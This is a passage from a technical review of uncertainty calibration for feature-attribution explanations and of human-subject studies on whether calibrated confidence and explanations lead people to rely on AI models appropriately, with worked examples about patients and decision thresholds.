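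Calibration made the confidence fall faster for RISE and especially for Meaningful Perturbation, but it had little effect on the gradient methods. When the researchers tried a range of temperatures with Meaningful Perturbation, the best explanations came from the temperature that calibrated the model. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the model's confidence, and fixed settings determine how much size and smoothness count. Changing the temperature changes how much they count relative to the drop in confidence, so calibration may have helped partly by making up for settings that the researchers hadn't tuned. They also left out three methods that calibration had barely affected in early trials and didn't test LIME or SHAP, so the advice in the title is broader than the evidence.

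Scafarto and colleagues calibrated their models only on ordinary images. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) examined calibration on altered images in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. Calibration still has a clear meaning for these images because each keeps its original label.

They define the value of a set of features S as the drop in log loss when the model sees S instead of having every feature hidden. Splitting the log loss into information and calibration error gives

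value of S = KL(P(Y)‖f_∅) + I(f_S;Y) − calibration error of f_S

where f_S is the model's output when it sees only S, and f_∅ its output when it sees nothing. The first term is zero if the model outputs the overall label frequencies when it sees nothing. Features can therefore look almost worthless because the model is overconfident when it sees them, just as overconfidence wastes most of the information in the scores of the 1,000 patients.

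The table shows the largest calibration error, measured as a KL divergence, that Decker and colleagues found as they blacked out more of each image. To correct this error, their method ReCalX fits a separate temperature for each range of the share blacked out, such as 10% to 20%. For each range, it uses 200 labelled images with ten altered copies of each.

| Image classifier | Uncalibrated | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
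|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest error for ViT and in seven of eight tests on tabular data, so a temperature that suits complete cases can be wrong for altered ones.

The explanations also improved, though less. Decker and colleagues removed features in order of importance, retrained the model and measured the rise in its loss. On electricity price data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with ReCalX's ranking and by 24% with the original one. Explanations also changed less when the researchers slightly altered an image. The average change fell in all 24 comparisons, by 3% to 23%. An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based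 Explanations* (2025), compared explanations with the regions people consider important. For DenseNet, the rank correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 with Shapley values and from 0.19 to 0.21 with LIME.

These tests mostly measure how well an explanation describes the data. Retraining shows which features a new model needs, but the original model may have relied on others. ReCalX also changes the scores for altered cases, so it explains a corrected version of the model. This explanation suits someone who wants to learn which features are informative. An auditor who wants to know how the deployed model behaves when data are missing needs the original scores.

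Decker and colleagues also prove a limit on the error that miscalibration can cause in a single explanation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error of the contributions is at most

2 × largest calibration error + √(8 ln(1/δ))

At 95% confidence the second term is 4.9, but Shapley contributions to a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error can't exceed 4. The bound therefore doesn't narrow the possible error, even for a perfectly calibrated model, and the case for ReCalX on individual predictions rests on the experiments.

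### Venn-Abers calibration

Even with good scores, a user may wonder how precise a feature's weight is. Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, attach an interval to each weight. They start from Venn-Abers calibration, which Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, designed for predictions with two labels:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the model didn't train on, and record its score for each.
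2. Add the new case with a pretended label of 0, and fit an isotonic regression to all the scores and labels. Its value for the new case is p₀.
3. Repeat with a pretended label of 1 to get p₁.
4. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁. If a single number is needed, use p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

Suppose ten of the held-out patients have the same score as the new patient, and eight of them are ill. If the other scores don't affect the fit here, p₀ is 8/11, or 0.73, and p₁ is 9/11, or 0.82. The single probability is 0.75.

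Isotonic regression on its own often produces miscalibrated probabilities, according to *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015). Vovk and Petej proved that one of the two Venn-Abers values, the one that used the correct label, is perfectly calibrated. The example shows why. If nine of the eleven patients are really ill, and the new patient is exchangeable with the others, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the eleven and so has a 9/11 chance of being ill. The guarantee holds for any model, and *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) applies the method to a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. But finding the calibrated value requires the true outcome, as *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out.

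The Venn-Abers guarantee concerns calibration averaged over random draws of the held-out cases, so a Venn-Abers interval is not a confidence interval and can miss the true probability. Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues (2024) mistakenly state in *Fast Calibrated Explanations* that the interval must contain it. Suppose the true rate of illness among patients with a certain score is 80%. With ten held-out patients at that score, the interval contains 0.8 only if exactly eight are ill, which happens 30% of the time. With 500, the interval is only 0.002 wide and contains 0.8 less than 5% of the time.

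Also, the "true probability" is the rate among cases with the same score, not the individual patient's probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the interval as a prediction of this rate, P(Y = 1 | f(X)). The earlier cancer model gave a score of 0.6 to groups with rates of 100% and 20%. With 500 held-out patients, 300 of them ill, the interval would be 0.599 to 0.601, which is wrong for both groups. A wide interval is still useful as a warning that the model has few similar cases to learn from.

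### How Calibrated Explanations works

Calibrated Explanations applies Venn-Abers calibration to the patient and to altered versions of the patient:

1. Compute the patient's calibrated probability p and its interval.
2. Choose a feature and change its value, leaving the others alone. For a category, try every other category. For a number, pick a nearby threshold and try three typical values from the other side of it.
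3. Run the model on each altered patient and apply Venn-Abers calibration to the score, which gives p′, p′₀ and p′₁.
4. Average these values over the altered patients, and compute the weight as p − average p′. Its interval runs from p − average p′₁ to p − average p′₀.
5. Repeat for every feature, and show each weight with a rule that states when it applies.

In the paper's main example, a model gives a patient a calibrated probability of diabetes of about 0.60. The rule "glucose above 106.5" has a weight of +0.11, so the probability would average about 0.49 if glucose were below the threshold. This weight is easier to interpret than a Shapley value because it describes a specific change and the model's resulting output. The patient's young age has a weight of about −0.07. Blood pressure has a small weight with an interval that includes zero, so even the direction of its effect is unclear.

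The intervals reflect how few held-out cases have scores like those of the altered patients. They leave out other sources of error, including the uncertainty in the original probability p. If the altered patients in the glucose example had an average interval of 0.42 to 0.55, the method would report a weight between 0.05 and 0.18. But if p had an interval of 0.55 to 0.66, the weight could be anywhere from 0 to 0.24.

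The intervals also leave out the variation from retraining. Löfström and colleagues retrained and recalibrated models on resampled data 30 times for each of 25 datasets. The weight of the most influential feature had an average variance of 0.015 for boosted trees and 0.012 for random forests. These correspond to standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.11, as large as the weight of glucose in the example. They call the method fairly robust because the models' own probabilities varied about as much. That is a reasonable defence, but a user who sees one narrow interval would not know about this variation. The explanations don't change if the model and held-out cases stay the same, because the method doesn't rely on random copies as LIME does.

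The guarantee for predictions also doesn't carry over to the weights. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out cases, and a patient with an artificially changed glucose level isn't. Such a patient also has no outcome, so no one can determine which of the two values used the correct label. The PyPI page for the *calibrated-explanations* software describes the uncertainty intervals as valid within each group when users calibrate separately by, for example, gender. Separate calibration can extend the Venn-Abers guarantee to predictions within each group, but not to the weights. The experiments in *Calibrated Explanations* measured only how much the weights varied, not how often the intervals contained a correct value.

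*Fast Calibrated Explanations* cuts the average time per explanation from 0.22 to 0.002 seconds by altering the held-out calibration cases in advance instead of altering the patient's data. As a result, a feature's weight now measures how the patient's calibrated probability would differ if that feature had been noisy in the calibration data, and it no longer comes with a rule.

### What could "a calibrated explanation" mean?

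A weight of +0.11 for glucose can't be checked against an observed frequency, as a probability can, because no one observes glucose contributing 0.11 to an illness. Löfström and colleagues call an explanation calibrated when it explains calibrated probabilities. This requirement is sensible, but it concerns only the model, so an explanation with randomly chosen weights could meet it.

The calibration of intervals can be checked by counting how often they contain their target, provided the target is clear. Watson and colleagues use conformal prediction to give a range for each feature's Shapley value in the next case. In their tests, the 90% ranges contained the next value between 89.5% and 90.4% of the time. This shows only that the ranges describe how contributions vary from case to case, because the same procedure would work equally well on random numbers.

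A better test is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on altered inputs. Suppose an explanation gives a 90% interval of 0.05 to 0.18 for how much the score would fall if a patient's glucose were lowered to a given level. Anyone with access to the model can make the change and check. If only 70% of such intervals contain the actual change, the explanation is overconfident in the same sense as a forecast would be. The test requires no outcome data and could apply to any method that makes such predictions. Very wide intervals would pass, so a fair comparison should also reward narrow ones. The result also depends on which changes the tester makes, because a method that does well on small changes may do badly on large ones.

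Chen, Du and Ji tried a simple version of this test. They showed human evaluators a text, the model's prediction and the words that lowered its confidence, and asked whether removing those words would raise it. The evaluators were right 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the explanation method. In nine of 12 comparisons, they did better at this than at guessing the model's label from its most important words. However, the researchers had chosen words whose removal tended to raise the model's confidence, so someone who always answered "yes" might have done about as well. A harder test would include words with no effect and ask how much the confidence would change.

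One could also test explanations against real outcomes by grouping cases that have the same score and the same main reason. If patients with a score of 0.8 are ill 95% of the time when the main reason is the blood marker, but only 65% of the time when it is fever, the score is miscalibrated given the explanation. This is a form of grouping loss, so an ordinary reliability diagram could miss it. The test shows a doctor which reasons to be wary of, but it doesn't show whether the blood marker or the fever really caused the model's score.

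## Do calibrated confidence and explanations lead people to trust a model when they should?

People can ignore a reliable model or follow an unreliable one. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) therefore distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is an attitude of the user. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. In their account, warranted trust can come from the model's reasoning or from its observed behaviour. An explanation can provide evidence about the reasoning, and a calibrated confidence score can provide evidence about the behaviour. For someone who decides about one patient at a time, warranted trust means relying on the model when it deserves reliance and not otherwise, so raising trust in every case can do harm.

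The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, but what they report may not match what they do. Agreement, the share of final decisions that match the model's, measures behaviour, but it includes cases where the person would have made the same decision alone. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the model's answer. If someone first disagrees with the model on 20 of 100 cases and adopts its answer in 5 of them, agreement is 85% but switching is 25%.

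To tell whether trust is warranted, researchers also have to check whether the model was right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) did this for quiz teams. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer.

### When calibration changes a decision

Suppose a treatment is dangerous and the illness is mild, so that treating a healthy person costs 9 and leaving an ill person untreated costs 1. If the probability of illness is p, treatment has an expected cost of 9(1 − p), and no treatment has an expected cost of p. Treatment is cheaper only if p is above 90%. More generally, as Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show, a doctor should treat when

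P(ill) > G_healthy / (G_healthy + G_ill)

where G_healthy is the gain from leaving a healthy person untreated instead of treating them, and G_ill is the gain from treating an ill person.

In the running example, 400 of the 500 patients with a score of 0.95 are ill. A doctor who reads the score as a 95% chance of illness treats all 500, including 100 healthy people, at a cost of 900. If the hospital recalibrates the score to 0.80, the doctor treats none of them and the cost is 400. The score provides 0.278 bits of information about the illness both before and after recalibration. The table gives the total cost for all 1,000 patients, including those with low scores, and compares it with the cost of the best decision a doctor could make without the model.

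| Cost of treating a healthy person | Cost of missing an ill person | No model | Original scores | Recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 200 | 200 |

Recalibration changes a decision only when it moves a score across the decision threshold. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Scores of 0.95 and 0.80 are both above it, so the model is very useful with or without recalibration. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the overconfident model is worse than having no model, and recalibration only makes it as good as having none.

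### An early test of confidence and explanations

These calculations assume that the doctor follows the score exactly and knows nothing else. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested what people do with a model's predictions. They asked 72 people to guess from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone in American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants guessed the answer for each of 40 cases and then chose whether to use the model's prediction instead. A right final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2. Some participants saw the model's confidence, written as "correct 8 times out of 10", and the researchers had checked that these numbers were well calibrated.

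Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. Showing confidence helped people trust the model in the right cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for people and the model. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. Distrusting a doubtful prediction helps only if the person can make a better one. When the model was confident, people seldom disagreed with it, so trusting it more could correct few mistakes. Some participants knew that their model lacked a person's marital status, which they could see, but this didn't noticeably change how much they trusted it.

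In a second experiment, nine more people saw Shapley contributions instead of confidence. They switched about equally often at every confidence level, and their final accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower. Nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, participants apparently didn't work out the model's confidence from the chart, though they could have, because the contributions for and against a high income nearly cancel when the model is unsure.

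Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, studied an explanation that shows uncertainty. They asked 196 people to imagine choosing a program that reads handwritten digits. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw examples of individual images and a map of the whole dataset, which marked the images for which the model's predictions were uncertain. People who compared the maps of two models put more trust in the model with fewer uncertain images. But they found the map no more satisfying or trustworthy than the other group found the accuracy figures.

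By design, the model with fewer uncertain images was also the better one. An overconfident model would also have few uncertain images, so the experiment doesn't show that people can recognise miscalibration from such a map. Participants only rated the models and never had to act on a prediction.

### Trials with language models

A language model usually gives an argument for its answer without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how these explanations affect reliance. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. An answer could come with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. In the table, final accuracy is the average over right and wrong AI answers.

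| Shown with the answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, although that difference may be due to chance. Sources helped more because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the true answers sounded implausible.

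Showing uncertainty instead of an argument has also had mixed results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with a language model's answer, four of them right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words. Participants' accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. Shading raised agreement with right answers from 83% to 89%, but also with wrong ones from 52% to 57%.

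People who saw a score for each step searched the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for those who saw no uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that such displays replace independent checking. However, people with step scores searched for 34% of the questions the model got wrong and only 16% of those it got right, so the display may have mostly saved them unnecessary searches. The trial is weak evidence about calibrated scores, because the researchers didn't select the scores for accuracy and suspect that overconfidence is one reason the displays failed to help.

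People can also rely on a model too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were 49.8% accurate after seeing the answers of a model with a reported track record of about 76%. Adding explanations made them more confident but not more accurate (48.8%). If the model performed as it had in the past, participants would have done much better by accepting every answer. The more confident they were at first, the less likely they were to adopt an answer that conflicted with their own.

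A more promising approach is to match an explanation's wording to the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in a model's answers was generally less well calibrated than the model's own confidence. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises these experiments with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence, people's calibration improved for all three models tested, and so did their ability to spot wrong answers. They applied this rule to responses they had already collected, so it still needs testing with people who see only matched explanations.

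### Can explanations expose a flaw?

The best argument for explanations is that they can reveal when a model has learned the wrong thing. LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", and Zhang and colleagues cite another case in which explanations showed that an image classifier took snow as a sign of a husky. These findings help a developer decide whether to use or repair a model. But an explanation helps a reader judge a single prediction only if it looks worse when the prediction is wrong and the reader notices the difference.

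Explanations sometimes help people avoid relying on wrong answers. Of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on those with consistent explanations or none. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

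Subtler flaws are easier to miss. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on chains of reasoning with known errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the final answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Cresswell also points out that explanations may fail to show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, and may describe the model less faithfully for some groups of people than for others.

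Asking a model for arguments on both sides of its answer can reduce misplaced trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust, the share of wrong answers among those a person believes. It was 41.9% when people saw the model's full reasoning and 43.6% when they saw a summary. Explanations that argued only for the answer produced especially high false trust, while those that gave both its merits and its faults produced the least. These percentages depend on how many wrong answers the researchers included, because someone who believes every answer has a false trust rate equal to the model's error rate. The comparison between kinds of explanation is therefore more informative.

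### Why calibrated confidence can mislead a person who knows more

A doctor often knows things that the model doesn't, such as how a patient looks or which drugs the patient takes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a perfectly calibrated score can prevent a sensible person from making the best decisions in such cases.

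Suppose a doctor forms a view of each patient before seeing the model's score. The table shows the share of patients who are ill in each of four groups of 100.

| Doctor's own view | Score of 0.4 | Score of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubts the illness | 40% | 20% |
| Suspects the illness | 40% | 100% |

The score is calibrated, since 40% of all patients with a score of 0.4 are ill, as are 60% of those with 0.6. The doctor's view is informative too, because 70% of the suspected patients are ill and 30% of the doubted ones. But among the doubted patients, a higher score means a lower risk. This could happen if many of those with a score of 0.6 take a drug that raises a blood marker, and the doctor knows about the drug but it isn't an input to the model.

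Suppose that treating a healthy person carries a loss of 3 and failing to treat an ill one carries a loss of 7, so treatment is the better choice when the probability of illness is above 30%. The best policy is to treat everyone except the doubted patients with a score of 0.6, which gives a total loss of 500. A doctor who assumes that a higher score always strengthens the case for treatment will never find this policy, because that assumption only lets the doctor treat both groups of doubted patients or neither. Both options give a loss of 600, which is no better than ignoring the doctor's view and treating everyone whose score is above 0.3.

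Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence human-aligned if the true rate falls only when the model's confidence or the person's own confidence falls. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. The doubted patients would then get scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and the suspected ones 0.4 and 1. Treating everyone above 0.3 now costs 500. The doctor must record a view before seeing the score, and the hospital needs enough past outcomes at each level of the doctor's confidence.

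The researchers also proved a limit on the loss from imperfect alignment. Roughly, if the true rate can fall by at most α, some policy that treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act loses no more than

α × (G_ill + 1.5 × G_healthy)

per patient. In the example, α is 0.2 and the limit is 2.3, although treating everyone costs only 1.5 per patient. The guarantee is therefore useful only if α is small.

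They then analysed existing data from four tasks. In all four, people raised their confidence more when the model's confidence was higher, whatever they had thought at first. People with the model's help outperformed the model only at recognising cities from photographs, the task with the best alignment. The link between alignment and performance was less clear in the other tasks. Alignment was worst for predicting incomes, yet people with the model's help nearly matched the model there (AUROC of 79.9% against 80.0%). They fell further behind when dating paintings (82.0% against 86.7%), although alignment was better.

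*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later controlled test, an online game with 703 participants. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When the first guess was not the best one, people in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

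This design changed both what people knew and how closely the AI's confidence matched their own, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its members saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's confidence. This improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The adjustment removed less than half of the largest alignment error, so a better one might improve guesses more.

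Alignment should also make it easier to learn when to follow a model. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure the total loss from imperfect decisions while someone learns over T cases. With h levels of human confidence and b possible scores, this loss grows at least in proportion to √(hbT) in the worst case. If alignment is perfect, a simple learning rule keeps it to about √(hT log T), which doesn't depend on b. A doctor with three levels of confidence and a model with 100 possible scores would then need to learn three cutoffs instead of the right decision for each of 300 combinations. The result assumes that the doctor eventually learns whether each patient was ill, whether or not the patient was treated. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that people can adapt to an AI's confidence signals through experience.

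### What does the model add to what a person knows?

Two equally accurate models can differ in how much they help the same person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the relevant quantity is the combined value of the AI's and the person's information, which testing the AI alone doesn't measure. Among the quiz teams, for example, when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time. An AI's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the AI and the team tend to make the same mistakes.

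Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, turned this idea into a measure. Let R(V) be the best average payoff that an ideal decision-maker could achieve by using the information V. If D is the person's own decision, then

value that V adds = R(D, V) − R(D)

If the payoff is minus the log loss, this is the conditional mutual information I(Y;V|D). Jung and Nardelli's measure of an explanation has the same form, but with the model's prediction in place of the outcome. Other payoffs give different values. The patient scores carry 0.278 bits of information, but for a doctor with no other information they are worth nothing when the costs are 9 and 1, and 0.3 per patient when both costs are 1.

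Guo and colleagues used the measure to modify SHAP. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, divides the value that a prediction adds to people's own decisions among the model's features. They tested it with 421 people who guessed house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. They renamed two of the six features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people understood. The two AIs were about equally accurate, but the one with six features could add more to people's own guesses.

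With the six-feature AI, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points without an explanation and by 5.88 with ordinary SHAP, so ordinary SHAP made almost no difference. Also highlighting the features that ILIV-SHAP picked out helped a little, reducing the error by 6.94 points.

Averaged over the three displays, the six-feature AI reduced errors by 6.24 points and the four-feature AI by 5.96. With highlights, the four-feature AI reduced them by only 5.31 points, so its average for the other two displays must have been about 6.3, compared with 5.9 for the six-feature AI. The six-feature AI, which had more to add, therefore did better only when people also saw the highlights. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they created the gap in people's knowledge themselves.

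They also applied the measure to existing data on detecting fake videos. An AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value available from all the information in the study, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their final judgments contained about 30%, although copying the predictions would have preserved about 65%.
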